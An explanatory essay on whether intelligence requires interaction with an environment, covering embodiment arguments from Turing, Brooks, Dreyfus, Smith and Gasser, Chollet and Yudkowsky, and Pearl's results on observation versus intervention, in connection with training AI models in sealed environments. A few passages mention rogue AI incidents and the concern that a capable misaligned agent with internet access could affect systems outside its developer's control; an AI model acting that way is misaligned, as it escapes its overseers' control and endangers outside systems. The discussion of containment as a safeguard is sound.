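# Does intelligence need interaction with the world, and what would that mean for training AI in isolation?

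## The claim, and what it could mean to isolate a learner

In cognitive science, the embodiment hypothesis is the claim that "intelligence emerges in the interaction of an agent with an environment", as a result of sensing and moving. Linda Smith, a psychologist, and Michael Gasser, a computer scientist, stated it this way in *The Development of Embodied Cognition* (2005). An agent here is anything that acts, whether a baby, an animal or a robot. Smith and Gasser were arguing against an older tradition that treated intelligence as reasoning with symbols and paid little attention to the reasoner's body. They drew six lessons from the way babies develop and addressed them to people who build artificial agents.

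If Smith and Gasser are right, a developer who trains an AI system in a closed computing environment may be withholding what the system needs to become intelligent. The system might end up stunted, as can happen to children who grow up shut away from other people. The usual examples are the American girl known as Genie and the orphans of Ceaușescu's Romania. The question became practical in October 2026, when OpenAI said it trains its most advanced models without live internet access, as ETV Bharat reported in *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026). Whether the worry is sound depends on what counts as interaction and which kinds a closed environment removes.

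### Turing's child machine

The idea of educating a machine goes back to the early years of the computer. In the paper that introduced his test of whether a machine can pass for a person in written conversation, Turing (1950) estimated that about sixty programmers might need fifty years to write a program that could pass. He reasoned that an adult mind is the product of its state at birth, its education and its other experience, so a quicker way might be to program a child's mind and then educate it. He compared the child's brain to a new notebook, with little mechanism and many blank sheets, and hoped that so little mechanism would be easy to program. The experimenter would build one child machine, see how well it learned and then try another. Turing likened this to evolution, with the experimenter's judgement in place of natural selection.

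Bernardo Gonçalves, who has studied Turing's proposal in its historical setting, describes machines "whose intelligence would grow out of their own individual experiences". That is close to what Smith and Gasser said half a century later, but Turing thought the machine could do without a normal body. It would have no legs and might have no eyes. He cited Helen Keller, the American writer who lost her sight and hearing in infancy but still learned a great deal, as evidence that education can succeed as long as teacher and pupil can communicate in both directions by some means. Her case is weaker evidence than he needed, since she had a body, a sense of touch and a teacher at her side. But it does distinguish needing a particular sense from needing some exchange with a teacher.

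Turing's machine would learn partly from rewards and punishments, which would make whatever it had just done more or less likely to recur. He pointed out that if the teacher had no other way to communicate, the pupil could learn no more than the rewards and punishments conveyed. He imagined a child who had to discover the text of the poem "Casabianca" by asking yes-or-no questions and taking a blow for every "no". A yes-or-no answer can at best halve a set of equally likely possibilities, so picking one letter out of 26 takes four or five questions. Without guessing at words, the child would need more than four thousand questions for a poem of a thousand letters. Turing therefore wanted the teacher to have a separate, "unemotional" channel for giving information and orders in a language.

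Turing did not know whether to start by teaching the machine an abstract activity such as chess, or by giving it "the best sense organs that money can buy" and teaching it English by pointing at things and naming them. He thought both approaches should be tried.

The developmental psychologist Alison Gopnik has taken up his proposal and added an argument from biology. She notes in *A Separate Kind of Intelligence* (2019) that species of primates, marsupials, birds and whales that rely more on learning tend to have fewer young, a longer period of immaturity and more parental care. She thinks that childhood gives the young animal time to explore widely before it has to act efficiently. The pattern is a correlation, and it doesn't show which part of childhood helps animals learn. It is also a problem for the view that a learner must face the world unprotected, because adults who feed and guard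 a young animal remove many of the dangers from the world it explores.

### What the claim leaves open

Smith and Gasser's sentence can mean that interaction is part of what intelligence is, so a system that is not interacting is not intelligent (the constitutive claim). It can also mean that a learner needs interaction to acquire intelligence, but perhaps not to keep or use it (the developmental claim).

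Their paper supports both readings. Smith and Gasser write that the intelligence of babies is "distributed across their interactions and experiences in the physical world", citing walking machines that need no stored program for walking because their legs swing like two linked pendulums and fall into a regular step. Yet the paper ends on the developmental reading: "intelligence isn't just embodied; it becomes embodied". One of its examples, an unpublished study by Titzer, Thelen and Smith, fits that reading well. Parents gave eight-month-old babies either transparent or opaque buckets to play with. At nine months, the babies who had played with transparent buckets quickly found the opening in a clear box and took out the toy inside, while those given opaque ones failed. The first group had learned something from handling the buckets that they could later use on a different object.

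The two readings lead to different expectations for a sealed AI system. On the constitutive claim, a system is not intelligent while it has nothing to interact with, however its developers trained it, but it would become intelligent as soon as they connected it to an environment. On the developmental claim, interaction matters during training. A system that learned in isolation might still lack something after its release, while one that learned through interaction could later be isolated and lose nothing. The system that learned in isolation could not fully catch up if its development had sensitive periods, stages when missing experience does harm that later experience repairs only partly or not at all.

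Smith and Gasser's phrase "sensorimotor activity" suggests a body with muscles and sense organs, but in the first half of the same sentence they require only an environment that an agent can interact with. A program that types a command and reads the error message meets that requirement. Researchers at MIT gave AI agents virtual bodies in a simulated world called Clawblox, with no task and no reward, as Centrum.cz reported in *AI dostala virtuální tělo a volnost. Při hraní objevila nečekané fyzikální zákonitosti* (2026). The agents climbed hills, stacked blocks and tested how the world behaved. Six of them independently found that a block flies higher if the thrower jumps first, which the makers of the simulation had not known. If intelligence needs a physical body, neither example counts, but neither does internet access, and a language model is equally deprived with or without it. The worry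 about closed training environments therefore makes sense only if any environment that responds is enough.

How much of the benefit of interaction comes from acting, and how much from the input that action happens to bring? Someone who watches a barometer will learn that its needle drops before a storm. Pushing the needle down by hand and waiting for rain would show that the needle does not cause the storm. Pushing the needle is an intervention, meaning that the learner sets a variable instead of just observing it. Passive learning is learning from data that one's own actions did not produce, and active learning is learning from the results of actions one has chosen. In machine learning, "active learning" often refers more narrowly to programs that choose which examples a person should label.

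Three AI researchers, Emmanuel Dupoux, Yann LeCun and Jitendra Malik, made much the same distinction in a March 2026 paper, which The Indian Express described in *Why AI systems don’t learn on their own*. They say that learning from observation scales well and finds useful patterns, but has no connection to action and cannot tell causes from correlations. Learning from action is grounded in real consequences and can find new solutions, but needs an enormous amount of trial and error. They think that animals combine the two all the time, while AI developers combine them only in rigid ways set up by hand. Gopnik makes the related point that children go to some trouble to get data that might prove them wrong.

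Finally, a learner may get responses from an object or a person. Smith and Gasser describe an experiment in which a ribbon ties a baby's ankle to a hanging mobile, and babies as young as three months discover within minutes that kicking moves it. A mother who smiles back at her baby gives the same kind of response, but she also builds on what the baby does and steers the baby's behaviour towards patterns that other people share. Language then gives the child access to what others know, including things the child could not experience directly. Smith and Gasser add that knowledge in words may lack the richness of knowledge from experience.

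This last point is directly relevant to AI systems that learn from text. In the discussion after Gopnik's talk, the computer scientist Danny Hillis suggested that a machine, unlike a child, could be born with the experience of all the machines before it. Gopnik replied that copying without loss would be a mistake, because each generation needs some noise and variety to find anything new. Hillis was not persuaded, and neither had a worked-out result to support their view.

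### How developers build a current AI model

Developers first pretrain a language model on a very large body of recorded data. Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* describes text scraped from across the internet, the world's books in digital form, and models with hundreds of billions of parameters, the adjustable numbers that set how strongly the model's units affect one another. A program cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the training program compares these probabilities with the token that actually came next. The usual penalty is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave that token. With natural logarithms, the penalty is about 0.7 when *p* is one half and about 4.6 when *p* is one in a hundred. The program then adjusts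 the parameters slightly to lower the penalty, and repeats this over the whole body of text.

Pretraining is passive learning in a strict sense, since the next sentence is the same whatever the model predicts. In reinforcement learning, the stage that follows, the model receives a task, such as repairing a faulty program, and tools such as a web browser or a place to run code. It takes an action, sees the result and takes another. At the end, the training program scores the outcome and adjusts the parameters to make the actions in successful attempts more likely. This is active learning because the model's actions affect what it sees next, although the developer still chooses the tasks and the scoring. The two stages resemble the two channels that Turing wanted, with text carrying most of the information and rewards shaping what the machine does with it.

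Developers also test the model during training and before release. In these tests it may browse, write code and change files, but its parameters normally stay fixed. According to the Indian Express account of the paper by Dupoux, LeCun and Malik, all of a current model's learning happens before release. That is too strong if learning includes anything that improves later performance. The agents in Clawblox kept notes in text files, which helped them do better on many later tasks without any change to the underlying model's parameters.

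Reinforcement learning and testing both need an environment in which the model can act. A sandbox is a computing environment closed off from outside systems, so an AI system can act in it without affecting them. A simulator is a program that stands in for an environment and responds to the learner's actions. People usually use simulators because failure in the real environment is too expensive or dangerous. Vincent Mitchell, whose company General Intuition trains AI on recordings of video games, said in ETN's *Kielimallit eivät riitä roboteille* that nobody can teach a car to avoid collisions by repeatedly driving it into a wall, but a simulated car can hit the wall any number of times. The same article adds that a robot must eventually cope with the real world, and that robots still find it hard to handle objects that people handle easily.

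A sandbox keeps what happens inside it from getting out, while a simulator responds to what the learner does. A learner would learn very little in an empty sandbox, but might learn a great deal in one that contains a good simulator. OpenAI's closed environment has elements of both, since it holds stored web pages in which models can practise browsing and searching.

### Four things a learner can be cut off from

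Isolation can mean the loss of any of several things. One is information about the world, which a learner can get from its own senses or from other people's records. Another is the consequences of its own actions, because a learner that only watches or reads never finds out what would have happened if it had acted. A learner may also lack other agents who answer, correct and teach it. Books do not replace them, since the writer of a book cannot notice when a reader misunderstands.

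The remaining one is contact with live outside systems, which are real things beyond the learner's enclosure that it could change and that other people may depend on. For an AI agent these include websites and company servers, and for a child they are the house, the street and everything past it. A good simulator can supply consequences without this contact, but only those its program can produce. Live systems also change in ways no developer planned, and an agent can damage them. IANS's *Rogue AI threat* reports that OpenAI weighs the benefit of an internet connection, which helps teach a model web skills, against the risk that a capable and misaligned agent could affect systems outside the company's control.

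These losses can combine in different ways, as the four learners in the table show. The text-only model has only been pretrained, and the game-playing program learns by playing against itself.

| Learner | Information about the world | Consequences of its own actions | Other agents | Live outside systems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isolated child | Mostly lacks | Mostly lacks; a bare room offers little to act on | Mostly lacks | Lacks |
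| Text-only model | Has, at second hand | Lacks | Lacks, though it has their writings | Lacks |
| Game-playing program | Lacks, beyond the game | Has, within the game | Lacks, apart from copies of itself | Lacks |
| Sandboxed agent | Has, from stored records | Has, within the sandbox | Partly lacks | Lacks |

Most of these entries are matters of degree. Even a child in a bare room can move its limbs and feel the floor. A sandboxed agent may or may not be able to interact with other agents, depending on the developer. Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* reports that OpenAI's agents can communicate only with authorised agents. The text-only model and the game-playing program are nearly opposites, since the model has a vast supply of information but cannot act on it, while the program acts millions of times in a world that consists of a board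 and some rules.

The sandboxed agent and the isolated child fully share only the last column. A child shut in a room also loses most of the other three at once, so we can't tell from such a case alone which loss did the damage.

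## Philosophical arguments that minds need a world to act in

### Robots that use the world as their own model

In the 1980s a typical AI program kept a description of its surroundings and reasoned about it before issuing a command. Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at MIT, thought this was a mistake. *Intelligence Without Representation* (Brooks, 1991) describes dividing a robot's control program into layers that ran side by side, each connecting perception directly to action. In one robot the lowest layer avoided obstacles, the next made the robot wander, and the third sent it towards distant places. Brooks's robots ran unsupervised in ordinary offices, where one of them, Herbert, collected empty drink cans. Herbert's hand closed whenever something interrupted an infrared beam between its fingers, so the arm did not have to send the hand a signal on reaching a can.

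Brooks argued that a robot that can look at its surroundings at any moment doesn't need a stored copy of them, so the world can serve as its own model. He also argued that perceiving and moving took far longer to evolve than language and logic, which suggests that perceiving and moving are the hard part. From these premises, he concluded that researchers should build complete robots for real places and add abilities one layer at a time. In a companion paper, *Intelligence Without Reason*, Brooks (1991) made situatedness and embodiment the cornerstones of this approach. A situated robot deals with the place it is in, whereas older programs dealt with a description of one. An embodied robot experiences the world directly through its body.

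The first premise holds only for things the robot can sense now. Someone deciding whether to catch tomorrow's train cannot observe tomorrow's events. The cognitive scientist David Kirsh raised a similar objection the same year. Brooks was less extreme than some critics supposed. Jordanous (2020), in *Intelligence without Representation: A Historical Perspective*, quotes him complaining that people often thought he rejected internal representation altogether. He objected to a central store of knowledge kept separate from the circumstances in which the robot had acquired it.

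The approach worked for moving around and picking things up, but it did not extend to more abstract tasks. Brooks himself had asked how many layers a designer could add before their interactions became too complicated to manage. In *Building Brains for Bodies*, Brooks and Stein (1993) announced Cog, a robot with vision, hearing, a voice and skilled hands, which would learn to "think" by building on its bodily experience. Cog learned to reach for things it saw but never progressed to abstract reasoning. Brooks was right that handling objects is hard for machines, but language models have since become fluent without any bodily experience, so handling objects has not proved to be a necessary first step towards language.

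In *Intelligence without Robots*, the computer scientist Oren Etzioni (1993) agreed that researchers might want to study complete agents in real environments, but said that robots were neither necessary nor sufficient for this. An operating system or a database is also a real environment, and experiments in one cost much less. His proposal keeps Brooks's demand for an environment but does not require a body, which is roughly the position of a developer who trains an AI agent in a sandbox today.

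### Enacted minds and skill without rules

The biologist Francisco Varela, the philosopher Evan Thompson and the psychologist Eleanor Rosch went further than Brooks in *The Embodied Mind* (1991). They argued that what an animal perceives depends on what its body can sense and do. Animals with different colour receptors, for instance, sort the same light into different colours. An animal acquires these abilities through a long history of acting, both its own and its species'. On this view, cognition is the activity through which an animal "enacts" a world, rather than a process of copying a finished world into its head.

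This is the constitutive claim, but the premises don't establish it. They show that a creature with a different body would perceive different things, but not that thinking stops when activity stops. A chess player can work out a move with their eyes closed and hands still. Defenders of enaction can answer that the player's earlier activity made the thinking possible, but then they are defending the developmental claim instead.

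Varela had earlier worked with the biologist Humberto Maturana on a theory that treats living itself as a process of cognition. In *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment* (2026), Marcus Ma and Shrikanth Narayanan of the University of Southern California reply that we cannot assume intelligence needs an organism just because every intelligent agent so far has been one. They regard survival as a difficult, long-running goal in a changing environment, and think a sufficiently complex goal in a digital environment could take its place. This is a good answer to someone who thinks survival matters because it is difficult. It will not persuade anyone who defines cognition as something living things do, and no experiment could, because that definition is a choice about how to use a word.

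In *What Computers Can't Do* (1972), revised twenty years later as *What Computers Still Can't Do*, the Berkeley philosopher Hubert Dreyfus pointed out that a program following rules has to determine which rule fits the present situation. If it uses another rule for that, it needs a further rule to apply that one, and so on without end. People don't get stuck this way; an experienced driver sees ice and slows down without going through a list of exceptions. Dreyfus concluded that skill rests on a body's practised familiarity with situations, and that written rules cannot replace that familiarity.

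The regress shows that something other than explicit rules must settle how rules apply, but not that only a body can do so. A neural network adjusts its parameters to fit examples, without anyone writing down the rules it ends up following. So Dreyfus had a strong case against the programs of his time, which often failed on exceptions their programmers had not foreseen, but it has little force against a system that learns from examples.

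Ma and Narayanan also respond to another idea they find in Dreyfus, that the physical world contains more information than symbols can convey. They argue that a digital recording can capture a continuous signal without loss by sampling it at twice its highest frequency. Human senses are also limited, so people cannot tell a detailed enough recording from the original. But they address only the amount of information, and even a perfect recording leaves out the consequences of the learner's own actions.

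### What the six lessons from babies require

Smith and Gasser explain in more detail than any of these philosophers how acting might make a learner intelligent. They name a mechanism in each of their six lessons, and we can ask whether each mechanism needs a body or only an environment that responds.

The multimodal lesson is that a baby can learn without a teacher by using its senses to correct each other. When a baby turns an apple in its hand, the look and feel of the apple change together, so the baby can check sight and touch against each other. This requires two or more streams of input that change together when the learner acts. A robot with a camera and touch sensors has them, but so does a program that can both read a web page's code and see the page on a screen.

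Development is also incremental, because each new ability changes what the baby experiences next. In Smith and Gasser's example, an experimenter hides a toy under lid A several times, and the baby finds it. Then the experimenter hides it under lid B in full view, and babies of eight to ten months still reach for A. Babies stop making this mistake at about the time they begin to crawl. They stop earlier if wheeled walkers let them move around three to four months before they could on their own. Order matters in other species too, since opening a kitten's eyes early disrupts its sense of smell. Some artificial neural networks fail at a task when they get all the examples at once but succeed when the easy ones come first. A baby's growing body sets the order of its experience, but a developer can also put recorded data in order, so this mechanism doesn't require a body or even a responsive environment.

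The physical lesson depends most on a body, since only physical legs can swing into a regular step, but part of it concerns places. In one experiment, a toddler plays with one object on the right side of a table and another on the left. The experimenter removes both, directs the child's attention to the empty right side and says "dax". The child takes "dax" to be the name of the object that had been there. Children use the location as a label in memory, which saves them from working out what the speaker meant. Software environments also have stable locations, such as folders and addresses, which an agent could use similarly.

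Exploration lets a learner discover what there is to learn. Researchers followed four babies over the three months in which they learned to reach. Some hardly lifted their arms and had to become more active, while others flapped constantly and had to become less so. All of them made varied movements until they happened to touch a toy, and then repeated the movements that had worked. Learning this way requires an environment that responds to actions no one planned, such as a simulator, rather than a fixed body of text.

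Social learning requires a partner who adjusts to the learner. Parents imitate a baby's sounds, the baby repeats them, and the parents select the ones that resemble speech. One parent, showing a child a toy tape measure, stretched out the word "pull" for as long as the pulling lasted. Matching speech to movement this way requires something the child can see moving, although a teacher could correct a pupil's mistakes through text alone.

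The linguistic lesson is about how learning words makes a child quicker at learning more. A child first learns that this thing is a ball and that one a cup, then that balls are round and cups are cup-shaped, and later that solid, manufactured things with the same name generally have the same shape. After that, the child can learn a new object's name from one example. Smith and Gasser think it helps that words are arbitrary, so that similar objects don't have similar names. In computer simulations, networks got faster at learning words, but not when the labels overlapped. The networks had no bodies, though the researchers had to supply the categories that a child gets from handling things.

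So most of the mechanisms need an environment that responds, and only part of the physical lesson strictly needs a body. The general argument also has a gap. Smith and Gasser observe that babies learn in these ways and become more intelligent than any machine that existed in 2005. This gives machine builders a reason to copy babies, but it doesn't show that intelligence requires the same six steps.

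### Chollet's situational intelligence and Yudkowsky's reply

François Chollet, who created the Keras software for building neural networks, argued in his essay *The impossibility of intelligence explosion* (2017) against the prediction that AI systems might design ever better successors until machines far surpassed people. He objected that this prediction treats intelligence as a brain in a jar. His view is a form of situated cognition, which holds that thinking depends on its physical and social setting.

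He argued that there is no such thing as general intelligence, because the "no free lunch" theorem states that no problem-solving method does better than chance across all possible problems. He added that brains are fitted to bodies, and that a human brain in an octopus's body might not survive for more than a few days. He also wrote that children who grow up outside human culture do not develop human intelligence, and that even a gifted person ten thousand years ago, with no writing and a language of fewer than 5,000 words, could not have done much with the gift. He concluded that intelligence can grow only if the mind, its senses and movements, and its environment develop together, so improving the brain alone would achieve little.

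Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on risks from advanced AI, replied to Chollet in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017). He said he knew of no major technical writer who had claimed that problem-solving could happen independently of an environment. The disagreement was over how broad a range of environments one mind could handle.

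His answer to the theorem uses coin flips. After *M* heads and *N* tails, Laplace's rule of succession puts the chance of heads on the next flip at (*M* + 1)/(*M* + *N* + 2). Before any flips this is one half. After 150 heads and 75 tails it is 151/227, or about two thirds. The rule assumes nothing about which way the coin is biased, and it can learn any fixed bias. A person is more general still and would also notice if heads and tails alternated. A predictor that treats every possible sequence as equally likely still gives heads a probability of one half after a thousand heads in a row. The theorem averages over all possible worlds, and in the vast majority of them the past is no guide to the future. In a world with regularities, some methods are more general than others. People can walk on the Moon, where no human ancestor lived, because electrons and thrown objects follow the same laws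 there.

This refutes the premise about the theorem, but Laplace's rule still requires data from some flips. Someone can apply it by watching the flips, without tossing or bending the coin, so Yudkowsky's example shows general learning from observation and doesn't address whether some knowledge requires action.

Yudkowsky considered it an open empirical question whether the part of the human brain that controls movement could adapt to an octopus's body. He thought the answer mattered little, since people have learned to drive cars and fly aircraft, which evolution did not prepare them to do. On isolated children, he argued that the visual part of the brain develops badly without visual input because light was always present as it evolved. If one in ten children had grown up in complete darkness, brains might have evolved to wire up vision without light. Human brains may likewise need human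 company because it was always there. A child's need for company therefore doesn't tell us how much information the company supplies, or whether an engineer could supply it differently.

This reply undermines any direct inference from a child to a machine, but it isn't evidence that a machine can become intelligent without interacting with the world. Yudkowsky's evidence for that was AlphaGo Zero, a program that taught itself the board game Go. After three days of playing against itself, it had surpassed everything people had learned about the game. No human could do this alone, so some isolated learners can exceed the limits of an isolated human. But AlphaGo Zero had an environment that responded to every move, and the rules of Go fit into a few lines of code. Yudkowsky saw no strong reason why a more general program could not do the same for reasoning or science. It seems to me that one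 reason is that nobody can write down the rules of biology for such a program to practise on.

Yudkowsky also separated the claim that a mind needs some experience, which he accepted as a mathematical truth, from the claim that it needs so much that learning must be slow. He suggested that an AI system might learn to use an octopus's body in three days. Chollet had stated that our environment limits intelligence more than our brains do. In response, Yudkowsky imagined AI researchers thinking a thousand times faster in a virtual world, with computers but no new experiments in physics or biology. He guessed that progress might speed up by only fifty times. That is enough for his argument, but on his own figures the researchers' environment would still prevent most of the thousandfold gain.

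Boaz Barak, a theoretical computer scientist, took a position between the two on his blog. He agreed with Chollet that the individuals who changed history typically did not do so through intelligence alone, and cited the sad life of the prodigy William James Sidis. But he rejected Chollet's claim that science advances at a steady pace. He wrote that science speeds up because its results become tools for producing more results. A simulated population of average people would also speed up discovery if it were large and fast enough. Barak's first point reveals a weakness in Chollet's essay, which shifts between discussing intelligence and discussing achievement. The two are different, since a clever prisoner with no books or tools may achieve nothing.

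In October 2025, Chollet said that understanding "doesn't come from passive content consumption" and that people always build it for themselves (quoted in Willison, 2025). He was describing a learner who constructs and corrects mental models. A student can do much of that alone with a textbook and a pencil, so this version of his view requires an active mind more than a body or a culture.

### Minds without bodies or senses

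Functionalists define a mental state by its causal role in a system, meaning how it connects the system's inputs, other states and behaviour. On this view, the system could be made of neurons or silicon. In 1976, Allen Newell and Herbert Simon proposed the classic AI version of this idea, that a suitably organised system for manipulating symbols has everything general intelligence requires.

Suppose a robot learns for years and engineers then load its finished program into a second, identical robot. The second robot has never touched anything, but it will behave as the first one does, and a functionalist will say that it is just as intelligent. On this view, a history of interaction may explain where the program came from, but it cannot be part of what makes the robot intelligent. This is compatible with the developmental claim, since somebody or something still had to do the learning, but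 the functionalist denies that every intelligent system must have done its own.

Some people think AI has already settled whether intelligence needs interaction with the world. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, an AI researcher at Google, said in an interview with the Poggio Lab (*interview blaise aguera y arcas*) that he could not see how anyone denies that models are generally intelligent when they do many things better than people, even if their abilities are uneven. He added that he had not expected next-token prediction to achieve this. If he is right, a system can acquire most of its intelligence from records, and the developmental claim is false in its strongest form. His opponents object to judging a model only by what it can do.

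The philosopher David Chalmers asked a narrower question in *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?* (2023), where grounding is the connection between a system's internal symbols or states and the things they are about. He argued that there could be a "pure thinker", a being that thinks without having any senses. Thoughts about numbers, logic or one's own thinking do not seem to have sensory content, so such a being could have them. So the lack of senses does not by itself prove that a language model cannot think. The argument establishes only that a pure thinker is possible, and only for a limited range of thoughts. It does not settle how one could come to exist, or whether it could learn anything about physical things such as cups or rivers.

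Ma and Narayanan think that intelligence requires grounding but not a body. They define intelligence by four properties: motivation, the ability to predict, an understanding of causes, and learning from experience. They found that a system with all four would satisfy each of the five established definitions of intelligence they examined. They argue that a system could have each property without being physically present anywhere. Prediction needs no grounding, since language models predict without it. The other three need grounding because a system that only manipulates symbols has no basis for preferring one state of affairs to another and cannot find out what its actions change.

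The case that intelligence doesn't require a body is stronger than the case that it requires all four properties. If the four properties are enough for intelligence, and a system can have them without a body, then intelligence doesn't require a body. But the four could be enough without all being necessary. To argue that they are, Ma and Narayanan say that prediction alone would not satisfy any of the five definitions. They did not examine combinations of prediction with other abilities. They also leave open whether text alone can ground meaning. Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued that it can't, using a thought experiment about an octopus listening in on human messages.

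Their most relevant claim for isolation is that an agent learns causes by acting and receiving feedback. They say that interaction also answers John Searle's Chinese room, a thought experiment from 1980 in which a man who knows no Chinese answers questions in Chinese by following instructions for handling the characters. Searle had already considered putting the room inside a robot with cameras and motors, and replied that the man would just receive more symbols he did not understand. Interaction may well teach a system what causes what without persuading anyone like Searle that it understands.

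Ma and Narayanan's example of an intelligent agent without a body is a language model that roams the internet, writes its own tools and tries to earn money, with a human to get it past checks for bots. Their argument requires an environment with consistent rules that exists outside the agent's symbols. A sealed simulator could provide one, although this particular agent could not work without the internet. They also say that the reward must be grounded in "real-world utility", which is harder to arrange in a sealed environment. They concede that building a rich enough digital world is so difficult that artificial intelligence will probably arise first in systems with bodies.

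### The stronger embodiment view in 2026

Two papers from July 2026 defend a larger role for the body. In *Grounded world models in biological organisms and future embodied AI*, Pezzulo, Nuzzi and colleagues (2026) base their argument on the order in which people and machines learn. A world model is an internal representation that predicts how an environment changes, including in response to actions. A child has handled and dropped things before learning the word "fragile", so the child can connect the word to a world model they already have. Robot developers often work in the opposite order, starting with a language model and then adding vision and movement, so that everything else is built on knowledge from text.

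The paper describes brain circuits that seem to have first supported action and later taken on more abstract tasks. Rats have brain cells that fire when the animal is in particular places. When a rat learns to hold down a lever until a rising or falling sound reaches a target pitch, some of these cells also respond to particular pitches. When people work out how popular and competent fictional characters are, brain scans show a pattern like the one that accompanies movement through space. Many animals also have circuits that send a copy of each motor command to the senses, which a learner that never acts could not do because it has no commands to copy. The copy lets the brain cancel the sensations the animal causes itself and attend to changes from outside.

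Some of the same evidence limits what interaction can explain. Pezzulo and colleagues report that the brain's navigation system is largely in place before an animal has explored anywhere, and that moving about then adjusts it to the world. They also reanalysed other researchers' recordings of 109 neurons in a worm that was held still. The activity fell into separate patterns for seven types of movement, although the worm was not moving and received no feedback. Brains can also use their action circuits to plan or imagine without acting. A brain doing this is thinking without interacting, which is hard to reconcile with the constitutive claim.

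Pezzulo and colleagues do not claim that interaction is necessary. They say it is unclear whether mainly passive training will run into fundamental limits, and that active and passive learners may form similar representations of some things, such as space. Their case for interaction is strongest for robots and for machines that must get along smoothly with people.

Subhomoy Bakshi (2026), an attorney in New Delhi, argues in *What General Intelligence Requires* that general intelligence has 23 necessary conditions, including grounding, embodiment, causal reasoning and the passing on of culture. He draws them from AI research, anthropology, law and economics, and keeps a requirement only if at least two independent traditions support it. He borrows from the philosopher Jerry Fodor, who held that the sciences describe the world at different levels. For example, coins, notes and bank entries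 are all money, so no law of physics can define money. Bakshi says the 23 requirements likewise belong to different levels and cannot be reduced to one another. He concludes that no single advance, and no amount of further scaling, can produce general intelligence.

That conclusion does not follow. Physics cannot define money, but a printing press, which is a physical machine, can still produce it. One change to a system can alter it at several levels at once, however our descriptions of those levels are related. Another difficulty with Bakshi's list, which he acknowledges, is that humans are the only example of general intelligence he has to work from. He relies on a test of necessity to separate what any intelligence needs from what humans happen to have. Yet some of his evidence is about how humans come to think, such as the theory that people build abstract ideas from bodily metaphors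 like "grasping" a point. Such evidence cannot show that intelligence could not develop in another way. To his credit, he makes five predictions and says what result would refute each of them.

### Which claims evidence could decide

Of these arguments, only those of Varela, Thompson and Rosch and of Chollet directly support the constitutive claim, and both depend heavily on how one defines cognition or intelligence. Bakshi also makes embodiment part of what general intelligence is, though he offers tests. Ma and Narayanan require a capacity to interact, which an agent could keep even with nothing to interact with. The other arguments for embodiment concern how a learner becomes intelligent, and they yield predictions.

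| Argument | Claim it supports | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Brooks: build abilities up from perception and movement | Developmental | Abstract abilities in a system that never had the physical ones |
| Varela, Thompson and Rosch: cognition is activity | Constitutive | Thinking without activity, unless the definition excludes it |
| Dreyfus: skill comes from bodily practice | Developmental | Comparable skill in a system trained on examples alone |
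| Smith and Gasser: babies learn by acting | Mainly developmental | Learners that watch and do as well as those that act |
| Chollet: a mind cannot outgrow its situation | Both | A learner that far exceeds what its surroundings offer |
| Ma and Narayanan: causes require interaction | Developmental, and a capacity to interact | A passive learner that predicts the results of new actions |
| Pezzulo and colleagues: world models come before language | Developmental, without claiming necessity | Equally good world models from passive training |

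Language models have weakened Brooks's and Dreyfus's arguments, at least for abilities that people exercise through language. The remaining predictions depend mostly on whether a learner that only watches can learn what effects its own actions would have. Part of that question is mathematical, because for some environments one can prove what a passive learner cannot determine from its data.

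## Mathematical results on learning by watching and learning by acting

### Seeing and doing

Suppose a hospital records which patients take a certain pill and which recover, but not which patients are robust and which are frail. Half are robust and half are frail. The pill does nothing, so 90% of robust patients and 30% of frail ones recover whether they take it or not. However, 80% of the robust patients take the pill, compared with 20% of the frail. In the hospital's records, 78% of the patients who took the pill recovered, against 42% of those who did not, so the pill seems to work.

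Out of 100 patients, 40 robust and 10 frail ones take the pill. Of these, 36 robust and 3 frail patients recover, or 39 out of 50 (78%). The other 10 robust and 40 frail patients don't take it, and 9 robust and 12 frail patients recover, or 21 out of 50 (42%). If doctors gave the pill to all 100, 45 robust and 15 frail patients would recover, or 60%. The same number would recover if doctors withheld it from everyone.

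Judea Pearl, a computer scientist at the University of California, Los Angeles, developed a notation that distinguishes the two kinds of figure. P(recovery | pill) is the recovery rate among patients seen to take the pill, which is 78% here. P(recovery | do(pill)) is the rate when somebody makes the patients take it, which is 60%. The "do" marks an intervention, which *Generalization of Pearl's Front-Door Criterion* (2026) defines as removing the influence of whatever normally determines the variable. In the hospital, robustness is a confounder, meaning a common cause of the action and the outcome. An intervention would remove its influence on who takes the pill, as a randomised trial does by tossing a coin for each patient.

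Questions about seeing and doing make up the first two levels of Pearl's causal hierarchy. The third covers questions about imagining, such as whether a patient who took the pill and recovered would have recovered without it. Answering these requires a model of the underlying mechanisms, according to *3 layer causal hierarchy*, a short note on the university's website.

### What observations leave open

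No statistician could work out the 60% from the hospital's records alone. A second hospital would have identical records if all its patients were alike, half of them happened to take the pill, and the pill really did raise the chance of recovery from 42% to 78%. Giving everyone the pill would produce 78% recovery in the second hospital and 60% in the first, and an observer could not tell which hospital this is, even with more records.

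Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2021), in *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*, proved that this situation is typical. Their causal hierarchy theorem is about structural causal models, which list a set of variables and the mechanism that sets each one from its causes and from chance. For almost all such models, even complete knowledge of the observational probabilities leaves some effects of interventions undetermined. Here "almost all" means that exceptions exist, but a model with randomly drawn mechanisms has zero probability of being one. The theorem doesn't rule out learning a particular effect from observation. *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (2026) examines the practical question of how far one must go beyond observation to tell such models apart.

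The theorem applies to observations alone, and an analyst who adds assumptions can often learn more. If the records included robustness, the analyst could compare patients who took the pill with those who didn't, separately for robust and frail patients. The pill would make no difference in either group, and averaging 90% and 30% would give the correct 60%. But this works only if robustness came before the pill. If the pill had made people robust, the records would look exactly the same, with 80% of pill-takers robust and 20% of the others, yet giving everyone the pill would yield 78%. So the analyst still needs an assumption even when robustness is recorded. Bareinboim (2025) describes a general procedure for determining whether a given set of assumptions and data is enough to answer a causal question. Researchers often have to rely on assumptions and existing data because some experiments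 are not allowed, such as putting pregnant women under stress to see how it affects the fetus.

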